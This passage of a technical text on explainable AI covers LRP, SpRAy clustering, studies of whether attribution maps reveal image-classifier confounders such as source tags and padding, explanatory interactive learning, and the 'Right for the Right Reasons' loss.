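Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which produced the maps of the source tag, shares out the output score backwards through the network until every pixel has a part of it. If unit $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance that unit $j$ has already received, then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

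Under the conservation rule, each unit passes on exactly the score it received, so the total stays the same from layer to layer and the pixel scores add up to the output, $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$.

Suppose the score for "3" is 10, of which hidden unit A supplied 6 and hidden unit B supplied 4. The square contributed 2 to A and the strokes contributed 1. For B, the contributions were 0.5 and 1.5. Then

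$$R_{\text{square}} = \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 6 + \tfrac{0.5}{2}\cdot 4 = 5, \qquad R_{\text{strokes}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 6 + \tfrac{1.5}{2}\cdot 4 = 5.$$

The two parts again add up to 10. An LRP map of this image would split the relevance equally between the square and the digit, but the square's half would fall on only 16 pixels.

In the first layer, $z_{ij}$ is usually the pixel's value times a weight. A black pixel with value 0 therefore gets no relevance, which removes the three empty corners that input gradients would highlight. If the weights are equal, a pixel in the white square of a 0 also gets 8.5 times as much relevance as a pixel in the nearly black square of a 9. Lapuschkin and colleagues met this problem in the video games, whose background is black, and used a different rule in the lowest layers, which distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights alone. LRP has several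 such rules, which all conserve relevance but differ in how they treat negative contributions and how finely they resolve the image, so two LRP maps of the same prediction can look different.

Li and colleagues compared common explainers on faithfulness, localisation, stability and other measures, and found that none was best on all of them. Grad-CAM did fairly well on most.

All four explainers also show only where a confounder is, though the confounder is often a property of what is there, and more accurate arithmetic would not fix this. In Decoy MNIST, every training image has a square, and only its shade carries information about the digit. Delzer and Bender built a similar case from photographs of faces, each with a watermark in the corner that is usually bolder if the person is smiling. Their LRP maps mark the watermark, but a person looking at a single map has to work out that its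 boldness is the cue. Counterfactual explainers address this by changing the image as little as possible until the classifier's prediction changes. For one unsmiling face, the result was a picture with the same mouth and a bolder watermark.

### Sorting the maps with SpRAy

A developer who inspects maps one at a time may need to look at many of them to find a confounder. For example, four out of five horse pictures in PASCAL VOC have no source tag, so their maps cannot show that the classifier relies on the tag. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), a five-step method that Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, sorts the maps of a whole class into groups so that a person only has to inspect a few examples from each.

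1. Compute an LRP map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink the maps to one small common size. Lapuschkin and colleagues used 20 by 20 cells and got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.
3. Build a similarity graph. Two maps $i$ and $j$ get a link, $w_{ij} = 1$, if either is among the $k$ maps most similar to the other. Otherwise $w_{ij} = 0$. For $n$ maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues set $k = \log n$.
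4. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the matrix $L = D - W$, where $W$ holds the links and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the number of links of each map.
5. Use the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues to sort the maps into clusters, and look at the maps and images in each cluster.

The eigenvectors find the clusters because of an identity. For any list of numbers $v$, one for each map,

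$$v^{\top} L v = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(v_i - v_j)^2.$$

This is zero only if linked maps always have the same number. If the graph has two groups with no links between them, a list with 1 for every map in one group and 0 for every map in the other meets this condition, as does the reverse. The number of zero eigenvalues therefore equals the number of separate groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the corresponding eigenvalues are slightly above zero. The number of eigenvalues before a sudden jump to larger values, called an eigengap, then indicates how many groups there are.

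For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, the eigenvalues had clear gaps after the third and fourth. Inspection of the clusters gave four strategies for classifying a picture as "horse":

- detecting a horse and rider;
- detecting a source tag in a portrait-format picture;
- detecting hurdles and other parts of a riding competition;
- detecting a source tag in a landscape-format picture.

The tag appears in two clusters because SpRAy compares only the layout of the maps. A person has to recognise that both clusters concern the same cue, and that a tag is a wrong reason for a classification. For the neural network's horse maps, the largest gap between eigenvalues came after the first, which indicates a single group.

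Lapuschkin and colleagues also checked whether simpler statistics would have revealed the problem. Comparing the two classifiers' scores by class drew attention to birds, dogs and sheep, where the scores differed most, and not to horses, boats or aeroplanes. Splitting the horse pictures by whether they contained a hurdle was also misleading. Both classifiers found more of the horses when there was a hurdle, which could suggest that both used hurdles, but the network's maps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees. Pictures with hurdles often show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and that pose probably explains why the network did better on them.

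SpRAy works best when a classifier's strategies produce clearly different maps. Delzer and Bender made half of the zeros in MNIST red and every other digit white, and the maps fell into two clean clusters, one for colour and one for shape. In their other experiments, SpRAy performed poorly with more complex features and with datasets where very few images lacked the usual pairing of confounder and class. For features that overlap in the image, such as a colour cast and a texture, they recommend maps from deeper layers. Software can still cluster these maps, although a person cannot read them directly.

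### The padding behind "aeroplane"

The best evidence for SpRAy is its discovery of the aeroplane padding, a confounder its inventors had not been looking for. They had already inspected the neural network's maps for all twenty PASCAL VOC classes by hand and noticed nothing unusual about aeroplanes. They had also found that the ratio of average pixel relevance outside the object's bounding box to that inside it was low for aeroplanes, as it should be for a network that relies on the object. SpRAy, however, found large eigengaps for the class. One small cluster contained aeroplanes against a blue sky, with relevance concentrated along the top and bottom edges of the picture, where the researchers had padded it to make it square.

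To test whether the network used the padding, they made the images square in other ways and measured the change in the "aeroplane" score. Every alternative lowered the average score of aeroplane pictures:

- Filling the margins with random noise lowered it most, while the part of the map over the actual photograph stayed almost the same.
- A random uniform colour lowered it less than noise did.
- Sky blue lowered it much less than a random colour, and also less than cropping the picture to a square. In two example pictures, it even raised the score slightly.

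The researchers then repeated the test on pictures without an aeroplane. Adding uniform margins in a fitting colour raised the "aeroplane" score, much as the source tag had led the classifier to mistake a car for a horse. The effect was larger for the roughly 3,800 landscape pictures, padded above and below, than for the roughly 900 portrait pictures, padded at the sides. This fits the maps, where relevance was strongest at the top and bottom.

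These results show that plain margins influence the score, but Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the network did not mainly depend on them to recognise aeroplanes.

### When nobody knows what to look for

In the padding case, experts in explanation methods studied their own network with their own software. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations help people who don't know what the confounder might be.

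They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added one of three confounders to the images of a single class: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To verify that a network relied on the confounder, they measured how often adding it changed the answer. For a confounder $c$ that accompanies class $j$, the spurious score is

$$\text{SC}_{c,j} = P\big(f(x \text{ with } c \text{ added}) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\big).$$

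This score turns the single test with the tag and the Ferrari into a rate. Adebayo and colleagues called a network "spurious" if its score exceeded 0.85 and "normal" if all its scores were below 0.1. They then compared the explanations of the two kinds of network, using a visual similarity index for attribution maps.

When the researchers knew the confounder and chose images that contained it, attribution maps revealed the visible confounders, the tag and the stripes, but were less effective for the blur. On images without the confounder, the maps of spurious and normal networks were too similar to identify the faulty network conclusively. The maps also highlighted the confounder for some networks that did not rely on it.

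A user study tested the same question with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation, and rated on a scale from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend deploying it. Only one group had been told about possible spurious signals. No kind of explanation helped the uninformed group detect that the classifier relied on such a signal. The only kind that helped the informed group measures a network's response to a concept that the user names in advance, and it helped only when the signal was visible. Attribution maps did not help either group.

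The study is directly relevant to any method in which a person has to notice a wrong reason. But rating a classifier for deployment is a different task from marking suspicious regions on a map, so the ratings do not measure how well people would mark those regions. The finding about images without the confounder matters less to someone reviewing training images, since many of those contain it. The false alarms are a more serious problem for that reviewer, who cannot tell from a highlighted tag whether the classifier uses it.

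Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity measure was at fault. They applied it to artificial "ideal" maps, built to show the reliance perfectly, and to maps of pure noise. On the comparison meant for unknown confounders, where a lower similarity between the two kinds of network is better, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise 0.996. Because the measure barely separates perfect explanations from noise, it cannot show that real explanations are useless.

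They replaced it with a prediction task. For each confounder, they trained 200 networks on images of simple shapes, 100 that relied on the confounder and 100 that did not. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network had produced it, using 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on the other 30 of each. A score of 0.5 means guessing. For a small square in the top left corner, attribution maps scored 0.80 overall and about 0.9 on images that contained the square. The maps also scored 0.84 on images of the affected class without the square, possibly because a missing square is informative too. A ranking of the most influential training images scored higher than the maps, with 0.89 overall.

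The maps therefore contained a good deal of information about the networks' reliance on the confounder. But Cardozo and colleagues add that people often cannot see it, which agrees with the user study. Their classifier had learned from thousands of labelled maps of networks with the same confounder, and only the individual networks were new to it. A human reviewer has no such examples when the confounder is unknown.

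### Salience or reliance

The false alarms raise the question of whether an explainer would highlight a conspicuous tag whatever the classifier had learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience*, with the source tag in mind. They made three training sets from 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the confounded set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a translucent watermark. In the balanced set, half of each did, so the watermark could not help distinguish cats from dogs. The third set had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each set, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

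The networks' performance confirms that they learned different things. The figures below are the percentage chance that a network correctly ranks a random picture of one animal against a random picture of the other, where guessing would give 50.

| Training images | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
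| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

Only the networks trained on confounded images performed much worse when the watermark stopped matching the animal. If attribution maps reflected how much a network relied on the watermark, they should have highlighted it far more for these networks than for the others.

Clark and colleagues used five explainers, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, to measure the average importance of the watermarked area relative to the whole image. The ratio was about 2 when the test image had a watermark and about 1 when it did not, regardless of which images the network was trained on. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the explainer. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained 2% to 3%. The watermark's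 importance was highest for networks trained on images without watermarks. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network, produced similar maps.

In a further test, Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding of brightness, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black, and retrained the networks. The pictures and the networks' performance stayed practically the same, but one version of LRP and one other explainer now gave the watermark's area less importance when a watermark was present. Their scores had therefore depended on the size of the pixel values, as expected from a rule that multiplies each pixel's value by a weight, like LRP's basic rule. The other version of LRP still highlighted the watermark, which suggests that it responded to edges.

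A second experiment brightened or darkened whole pictures of animals and vehicles. The scores of networks trained on pictures whose lightness matched the class fell from 96.8 to 64.3 when lightness no longer matched. For four of the five explainers, the importance of lightness again depended mainly on how bright the test picture was and little on how the network had been trained.

Clark and colleagues conclude that these explanations depend more on how salient a feature is than on how useful it is for the task, and that earlier successes need to be re-examined. This is the most direct evidence against treating a map as a record of what a classifier has learned. However, the study used only one standard type of convolutional network, kept the explainers' default settings, and left out input gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME. It also ignored the sign of the scores, so it could not distinguish a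 watermark that counted as evidence for "dog" from one that counted against it.

Maps that highlight the watermark in networks trained without watermarks are also not clearly false alarms. These networks' performance fell from 89.8 to 87.1 on balanced images, so the unfamiliar watermark disturbed them somewhat. A map that highlights it may correctly show that it influenced the output, but this does not mean that the network learned it as a shortcut. In the balanced set, a network may likewise need to detect the watermark in order to discount it, and Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" such a network could make it worse.

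The original horse pictures also give some support to attribution maps. If salience alone had produced those maps, the source tag should have stood out for both classifiers, but it stood out only for the Fisher vector classifier. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers used different LRP rules for the two classifiers. However, the finding about the source tag doesn't depend on this comparison, because the edited pictures confirmed it without any map. Other claims of Clever Hans behaviour are based only on maps, and the watermark study is a serious objection to them.

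The three studies of how well maps detect confounders agree more than their titles suggest. In the watermark study, all five explainers gave the watermark slightly more importance when it had been informative in training, and the difference was highly statistically significant. A classifier trained on thousands of maps might be able to use such a difference, but a person looking at a few heatmaps would see a bright watermark in all of them.

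### Confounders in pretrained models

Developers often start from a network that someone else has trained on a large image collection, then adjust it or add a small classifier on top. Such pretraining can protect against a confounder, as it seems to have done with the source tag, but it can also introduce one. Lapuschkin and colleagues left open whether the padding method used in the ImageNet pretraining contributed to the aeroplane problem.

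Much pretraining now uses no class labels. The network learns to represent each image as a list of numbers, for instance by giving similar lists to two altered copies of the same picture. In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) found that Clever Hans effects are widespread in such models and in models that detect anomalies. On medical and industrial images, classifiers and detectors built on these models lost accuracy when the data changed in plausible ways. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the learning methods' built-in preferences for certain features. A confounder can therefore enter a representation before anyone labels an image, and a developer who trains only the final classifier cannot remove it from the layers below.

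## Explanatory interactive learning: the loop, its argument and its human teacher

Lapuschkin and colleagues showed that the classifier relied on a source tag to recognize horse pictures, but they offered no method for making it stop. Explanatory interactive learning (XIL), which Teso and Kersting introduced in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), provides one. A person can correct the classifier's prediction, its explanation or both, and the corrections go into further training.

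Friedrich and colleagues later divided the procedure into four modules: Select, Explain, Obtain and Revise. Two XIL methods can share three of these and differ only in the fourth, which lets researchers compare them.

### One image through the loop

A training image from Decoy MNIST shows a 7, with its square of shade 80 in the top right corner. A network already trained on such images relies on the squares. The procedure keeps a set $\mathcal{A}$ of annotated images and a set $\mathcal{N}$ of unannotated images. An annotation consists of a label and a judgement on the explanation, so a labelled image can still belong to $\mathcal{N}$. This 7 belongs to $\mathcal{N}$ because nobody has yet examined why the network classifies it as a 7.

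1. **Select.** The software picks the image from $\mathcal{N}$. It can pick at random, as Friedrich and colleagues did, or by a rule such as "take the images about which the network is least certain". A person can also choose.
2. **Explain.** The network predicts $\hat{y} = 7$, say with a probability of 0.99. An explainer computes a map $\hat{E}$, which highlights the top right corner more strongly than the strokes.
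3. **Obtain.** A person looks at the image, the prediction and the map. The answer is right, so the person confirms the label $\bar{y} = 7$. The corner should not count, so the person marks the square. The result is a mask with a 1 for each of the 16 pixels of the square and a 0 for the other 768. The software converts the mask into a correction $\bar{C}$, in whatever form the training method needs.
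4. **Revise.** The image moves from $\mathcal{N}$ to $\mathcal{A}$ with its label and correction, and the network trains again. Some methods add a term to the loss that grows when the explanation highlights marked pixels. Others add a copy of the image with the square repainted and the label kept.

The loop then starts again with another image. It ends when the budget of $T$ rounds runs out or the network is good enough.

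Teso and Kersting distinguish three cases, and the person's task differs in each. If the prediction and the explanation are both right, the person does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the correct label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person corrects the explanation. They designed the method for this third case.

Their scheme leaves out wrong predictions with right explanations, because they treat the explanation of a wrong answer as always wrong. This is too strict for attribution maps. A network may mistake a carelessly written 7 for a 1 from its strokes alone, and a map that highlights the strokes would then be correct. In their scheme, the person also provides no mask when the prediction is wrong, although a 7 that the network takes for a 3 because of its square is a very clear sign of the confounder. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues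 (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, kept the three cases but left the use of explanations for wrong answers to future work. In the version by Friedrich and colleagues, the person can correct the label and the explanation of any image.

### What a corrected label cannot do

XIL grew out of active learning, which reduces labelling effort. The software starts with a few labelled images and a large pool of unlabelled ones. It picks the images likely to improve the classifier most, a person labels them, and the software retrains the classifier. The person sees neither the classifier's prediction nor the reason for it. In a variant called coactive learning, the person sees the prediction and improves it, but still gets no explanation.

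Neither variant helps with the 7. The network already assigns the right label a probability of 0.99, so the loss on this image is $-\ln 0.99 \approx 0.01$. If a person confirms that it is a 7, training has almost no error to reduce, and the network can reduce what remains by relying on the square. If the network had given the 7 a probability of only 0.20, the loss would have been $-\ln 0.20 \approx 1.6$, and the label would have given training a substantial error to reduce.

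Active learners often choose the images about which the classifier is uncertain. A confounder that predicts the label well makes the classifier certain, so the person may never see the images on which it does the most damage. An XIL system that selects images by uncertainty has the same problem, even though it shows explanations.

Labels can still help if the pool contains exceptions. A 7 with a square of shade 180 would probably confuse the network, an active learner might well pick it, and the label "7" would then be evidence against relying on the square. The training set of Decoy MNIST has no such image. Teso and Kersting make the same point with the small coloured images by Ross and colleagues, in which the corner rule and the top-row rule always agree. A mask over the corners can indicate which rule the person has in mind, which no number of labels can do.

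### The argument and its premises

The case for XIL starts from the claim in the 2017 paper by Ross and colleagues that if "explanations faithfully describe a model's underlying behavior", then making the explanations fit expert knowledge should also bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge. Concluding from this that XIL can free a classifier of its confounder requires four premises, each of which implies a prediction that an experiment on Decoy MNIST could refute.

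| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| 1. The explanation shows what the network uses. | Repainting the square changes the answer although the map is blank there, or changes nothing although the map highlights it. |
| 2. A person can recognise a wrong reason. | People who see the maps fail to mark the square, or mark the strokes of the digit as irrelevant. |
| 3. Changing the explanation changes what the network computes. | After revision the map is blank at the square, but repainting the square still changes the output. |
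| 4. A network denied one wrong reason will turn to a right one. | After revision the square has no effect, but the network relies on another irrelevant feature or can no longer tell the digits apart. |

The conditional covers only the premises about explanations: if the explanation shows what the network uses, then changing the explanation changes the computation. These are two separate claims. An explanation map may describe an ordinary network well but stop doing so once training rewards a blank corner in the map, because training may blank that corner without removing the square's influence.

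XIL researchers acknowledge part of this. Schramowski and colleagues state that they assume faithful explanations can be computed and the person's feedback is faithful. Friedrich and colleagues say that they assume the explainers are correct, and that this is an open question. The evidence on maps of watermarks and on blank Grad-CAM corners already shows that this assumption fails for some explainers and networks.

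The conditional doesn't imply that the network will turn to a right reason. In the experiment with coloured images, the network switched to the top-row rule when a penalty kept it from using the corners. But Ross and colleagues had built the images so that only two rules would work, so forbidding one left only the rule that the person wanted. When they penalised both, the network did no better than guessing, though they warn against reading much into that accuracy because the penalty had to be so strong. A photograph offers many more than two rules, so a network may give up one wrong reason only to adopt another, as Friedrich and colleagues warn.

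Whether people can recognise a wrong reason is a question for psychology, and it could remain open even if a method passed every test of the other premises. If researchers supply perfect masks and accuracy recovers on images with random squares, that is evidence about the training method, but not about whether a person would have drawn those masks.

### Do people mind a wrong reason behind a right answer?

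Teso and Kersting tested this with 17 undergraduates from an introductory deep learning course. The students learned that a black-and-white image of 3 by 3 pixels is positive if its two top corners are white, and negative otherwise. They then watched a simulated system learn this rule in three sessions of five rounds each. Every session used the same images, predictions and labels. The predictions were wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two.

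The sessions differed only in their explanations. The first had none. In the second, the system marked the two pixels supposedly most relevant to each prediction, and from the fourth round on these were the two top corners. In the third, the marked pixels never settled on the corners. After each session, the students answered three questions, and the table gives the share who answered yes to each.

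| Session | Has it learned to classify correctly? | Has it learned the correct rule? | Would you like to check it on ten more images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 64.7% | 35.3% | 82.4% |
| Explanations reach the right rule | 76.5% | 64.7% | 70.6% |
| Explanations do not reach it | 29.4% | 11.8% | 41.2% |

Without explanations, 6 of the 17 students believed that the system had learned the rule. With good explanations, 11 believed this, and with bad ones, 2 did. Teso and Kersting take the low figure in the bottom right cell to mean that the students were so sure the system had failed that they didn't need to check further.

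The effect is large, but the group is small. The same people also judged all three sessions, so a student who has just seen explanations converge on the right rule may judge the next set more harshly by contrast.

Schramowski and colleagues redesigned the study to avoid this. They recruited 106 people through Facebook and a forum for computer science students, and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions: 33 saw no explanations, 36 saw explanations that came to match the correct rule, and 37 saw explanations that came to match a wrong one. The wrong rule was that an image is positive if the two pixels at the top right are white. Everybody saw 30 images. The simulated system classified half of the first ten correctly and all of the last ten. After each block of ten, participants rated their trust that it had learned the correct rule, and at the end filled in a standard questionnaire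 on trust in automation.

Trust in the rule was significantly higher after the last block than after the first in the group without explanations and the group with right ones. In the group with wrong explanations, it did not change significantly ($p = 0.20$), although the system's accuracy had doubled. In the final questionnaire, this group also reported significantly less trust than the group without explanations ($p = 0.0016$) or the group with right ones ($p = 0.0003$). People familiar with AI trusted the system somewhat more overall, but the conditions affected them in much the same way as everyone else.

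The tests found no significant difference in final trust between right explanations and no explanations. Schramowski and colleagues suggest that right explanations may raise trust early on, while the system still makes many mistakes, but the tests they report compare the blocks within each condition and don't address that suggestion. The study does show that people trust a system less when its reasons are visibly wrong, even if its answers are right.

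This task is quite different from recognising a confounder. The participants knew the whole one-sentence rule, and the explanation consisted of two dots that either matched it or did not. In the dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues, no kind of explanation helped people who had not been warned of a confounder. The two results are consistent if people are good at comparing an explanation with a rule they already know but poor at finding a fault they do not expect. Reviewing Decoy MNIST is closer to checking against a known rule, since anyone can see that a grey square is not part of a digit, while reviewing aeroplanes with padded margins is closer to looking for an unexpected fault.

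Participants in the two trust studies did not correct anything either. They watched and gave ratings, while a "knowledgeable annotator" in the simulation supplied the labels.

### Can people give good corrections?

In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (2026), Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues directly tested whether the order in which people see good and bad explanations distorts their corrections. A 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues had given reason for concern, because people who saw a system succeed early relied on it too much and people who saw it fail early underrated it. But in that experiment, unlike in XIL, participants chose which items to inspect and could not correct the system.

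Pesenti and colleagues showed people heavily blurred photographs, each containing one face. A blue box marked the region that had supposedly led a classifier to detect a face. The participants did not know that no such classifier existed. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face, and could not resize it. Some misplaced boxes overlapped the face by a quarter, and others missed it completely.

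The first experiment, with 359 people, varied when correct boxes appeared within one session of 40 images. Overall, every participant saw 60% of the boxes in the right place. The share rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for a third. The second experiment, with 354 people, had two sessions of 40 images. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. The participants then waited five seconds for a fake update of the classifier, after which all groups saw an identical second session with 60% correct boxes.

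The main measure was how much of the face the participant's final box covered, on a scale from 0 to 1. Order made almost no difference: the three groups averaged 0.76, 0.75 and 0.76 in the first experiment, and all three averaged 0.78 in the second session of the second experiment. In both experiments, some groups differed significantly in the gap between their scores for correct and misplaced boxes, but by no more than 0.04, which Pesenti and colleagues say may be noise.

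The order in which participants met the classifier's errors had one small effect on how much they agreed with it. Agreement was the share of the classifier's box that the participant's box covered. For misplaced boxes on difficult images, it was 0.19 in the group that had met most of the errors early and 0.24 in the other two groups. Early errors seem to have made people a little more sceptical when they could not see well. The effect did not carry over from one session to the next, perhaps because people start afresh when they believe the software has changed. Ratings of trust and perceived accuracy did not differ between the groups in either experiment.

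Image difficulty mattered far more than order. In the first experiment, the final box covered 0.88 of the face on easy images and 0.62 on difficult ones. Participants also did worse when the initial box was misplaced (0.69) than when it was right (0.80), so their feedback was less accurate where correction was needed.

People scored an average of 0.80 on correct boxes, where confirming every box would have scored 1, because they moved some boxes that were already in the right place. They did this mostly on difficult images, where the average was only 0.67. In XIL, this mistake would train the network to treat a right reason as wrong. On easy images, people hardly deferred to the classifier's errors. Their agreement with misplaced boxes was 0.14, close to the 0.125 that perfect corrections would have produced, since half of those boxes overlapped the face by a quarter.

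These are the best data on the quality of human feedback in an XIL task, and they are encouraging for tasks in which people know what to look for. But the participants only had to point out the right reason, a face, which everyone knows by sight. They did not have to notice an unexpected cue. A box with sharp edges is also easier to judge than a blurred heatmap that highlights a digit and a corner at once. The study involved no classifier, so it could not test whether training on these corrections would have improved one.

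### What giving feedback does to the person

Teso and Kersting presented XIL partly as a way to build justified trust, arguing that people trust a system more readily if they can understand and direct it. However, experiments on feedback alone have found that giving it can reduce trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, had people correct a simulated system for detecting objects in images. Giving feedback lowered their trust in the system and their estimate of its accuracy, whether or not the system improved in response. Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, reports three controlled experiments, with the same result for tasks that have an objectively correct answer.

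One plausible reason is that searching for errors makes them more memorable. The finding casts doubt on people's judgement of when the network is "good enough" to stop the loop, not on their ability to recognise a wrong reason. If their impressions do not follow the system's real improvement, someone has to measure that improvement on images without the confounder instead of relying on the teacher's satisfaction.

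At the start of the loop, the network has barely trained and can produce arbitrarily bad explanations, which may draw the person's attention to irrelevant parts of the image. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), an earlier version of Teso and Kersting's paper, therefore suggests hiding the explanations for the first few rounds.

### Masks in place of people

People sometimes correct real models through explanations. Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Kulesza and colleagues in which laypeople quickly adapted spam filters to their own needs. But that study dealt with text, and most XIL experiments on images involve no human feedback.

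Teso and Kersting simulated the annotator in all their tests of accuracy and assumed that the corrections were right and complete. They note that real corrections may be incomplete or noisy, especially from non-experts. For their decoy version of Fashion-MNIST, they added copies of every training image with the square's pixels randomised, so the result did not depend on anyone's ability to spot the square.

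Friedrich and colleagues did much the same on a larger scale. In their main comparison, each of the 60,000 training images of Decoy MNIST came with a mask, which was easy to produce because their own software had painted the squares. The correction was part of training from the beginning, so no person inspected a map and reacted to it. At six seconds an image, the limit in the experiments by Pesenti and colleagues, one person would need 100 hours to draw those masks. Friedrich and colleagues also tested deliberately bad masks, but these followed fixed patterns, such as covering only the top half of the square, rather than errors people had made.

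Ready-made masks take little effort to obtain, are identical for every method, and let researchers study the training step without the variation that people would add. But the results then depend on a teacher who knows the confounder in advance and never makes a mistake, which is what the second premise was supposed to establish.

Schramowski and colleagues came closer to using a real teacher in a study of sugar beet. They had 2,410 images of small discs cut from leaves, some healthy and some infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot. The images were hyperspectral, recording many more wavelengths than the three of an ordinary colour photograph. A network told healthy from infected discs with 99% accuracy, which the researchers found suspicious for such a difficult task. Its Grad-CAM maps showed that for infected discs it relied on the agar, the nutrient gel on which the discs lay. The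 gel reflected light differently in the two groups.

A plant physiologist examined the predictions and attribution maps and decided that the background is always a wrong reason. The researchers then used this judgement to make a mask for each image that marked everything except the leaf. The expert recognised a wrong reason that nobody had planted, but she gave a single verdict for the whole collection, and the researchers describe the interaction as simulated. One verdict could be applied to every image because the background is irrelevant in all of them and its outline is easy to compute.

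Marking the right reasons would have been harder for the same expert. About half of the infected samples showed no visible spots, and Schramowski and colleagues write that even an expert cannot be certain what a valid explanation should look like at an early stage of the disease. Friedrich and colleagues expect wrong reasons to be easier to name in general, since the irrelevant part of an image is usually much larger than the relevant part. This favours methods in which people only have to identify what a network should ignore.

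## Penalising attention to the wrong region

A mask over the corner square marks the pixels a network should ignore, but it has no effect until training uses it. Ross and colleagues added a term to the loss that grows with the network's sensitivity to the marked pixels. Later authors call this method RRR, after the title of the 2017 paper, "Right for the Right Reasons".

### The loss

If a network ignores a pixel, its output stays the same when the pixel becomes slightly brighter, so the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel is zero. RRR squares this derivative, because a negative value shows dependence as much as a positive one does, and adds up the squares over all marked pixels in all images. The complete loss is

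$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_{nk}\log\hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2 .$$

- $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives class $k$ for image $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Together they form the cross-entropy, the usual loss for wrong answers.
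- $x_{nd}$ is the value of pixel $d$ in image $n$, and $A_{nd}$ is the mask, with a 1 where a person has marked the pixel as irrelevant.
- $\lambda_1$ sets the strength of the penalty on wrong reasons.
- $\lambda_2$ sets the strength of weight decay, a common device that keeps all parameters $\theta_i$ small. Ross and colleagues used 0.0001.

An image without a mask has only zeros in its row of $A$, so it contributes to the cross-entropy but not to the penalty. A developer can therefore mix annotated and unannotated images. A mask of all ones would penalise sensitivity to every pixel. Drucker and Le Cun showed in 1992 that such a penalty can improve a network's performance on new images.

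The loss shrinks the gradients of irrelevant pixels but does not enlarge those of relevant ones. Ross and colleagues give two reasons. A relevant pixel can properly have a small gradient when the image is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. The gradient of an irrelevant pixel, however, should be zero.

They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked pixels, because people draw masks imprecisely. If a mask accidentally covers part of a stroke, a soft penalty still lets the network use that part when the gain in accuracy is large enough.

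Training with this loss takes more computation than usual. Ordinary training differentiates the loss with respect to the parameters. The penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the pixels, so training has to differentiate a second time:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat{y}_{nk}.$$

This mixed derivative measures how changing a weight would change the network's sensitivity to a pixel. When Friedrich and colleagues trained their small convolutional network on Decoy MNIST for 50 epochs (passes through the training set), ordinary training took 96 seconds and RRR took 492.

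### What the penalty does to the two cues

In the two-weight model of the corner square, the score is $z = w_s s + w_c c$, where $s$ stands for the square and $c$ for the digit cue. Let $p = \sigma(z)$ be the probability of the label $+1$, and suppose a person has marked the square. The sum of the log-probabilities is $\log p + \log(1-p)$, and its derivative with respect to $s$ is

$$w_s(1-p) - w_s p = w_s(1-2p).$$

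Each image therefore adds $\lambda_1 w_s^2(1-2p)^2$ to the loss. For a confident prediction with $p = 0.99$, the derivative is $-0.98\,w_s$. The derivative of the probability would be only $p(1-p)w_s \approx 0.01\,w_s$, so a penalty on it would almost vanish once the square had made the prediction confident. Ross and colleagues report that penalising log-probabilities worked best in practice, and that summing over the classes gave slightly more stable results than using the predicted class alone.

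The penalty is zero at $p = 0.5$, however large $w_s$ is. In this model both weights start at zero, so training begins at $p = 0.5$ and the penalty does not stop the network from beginning to use the square. The penalty takes effect as the predictions become confident.

The table shows the weights that minimise the loss for three values of $\lambda_1$. For this calculation, $\lambda_1$ multiplies the average penalty per image, and there is no weight decay.

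| $\lambda_1$ | $w_s$ | $w_c$ | Accuracy when the square matches the label | Accuracy when the square is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 1.2 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.26 | 1.6 | 90% | 90% |
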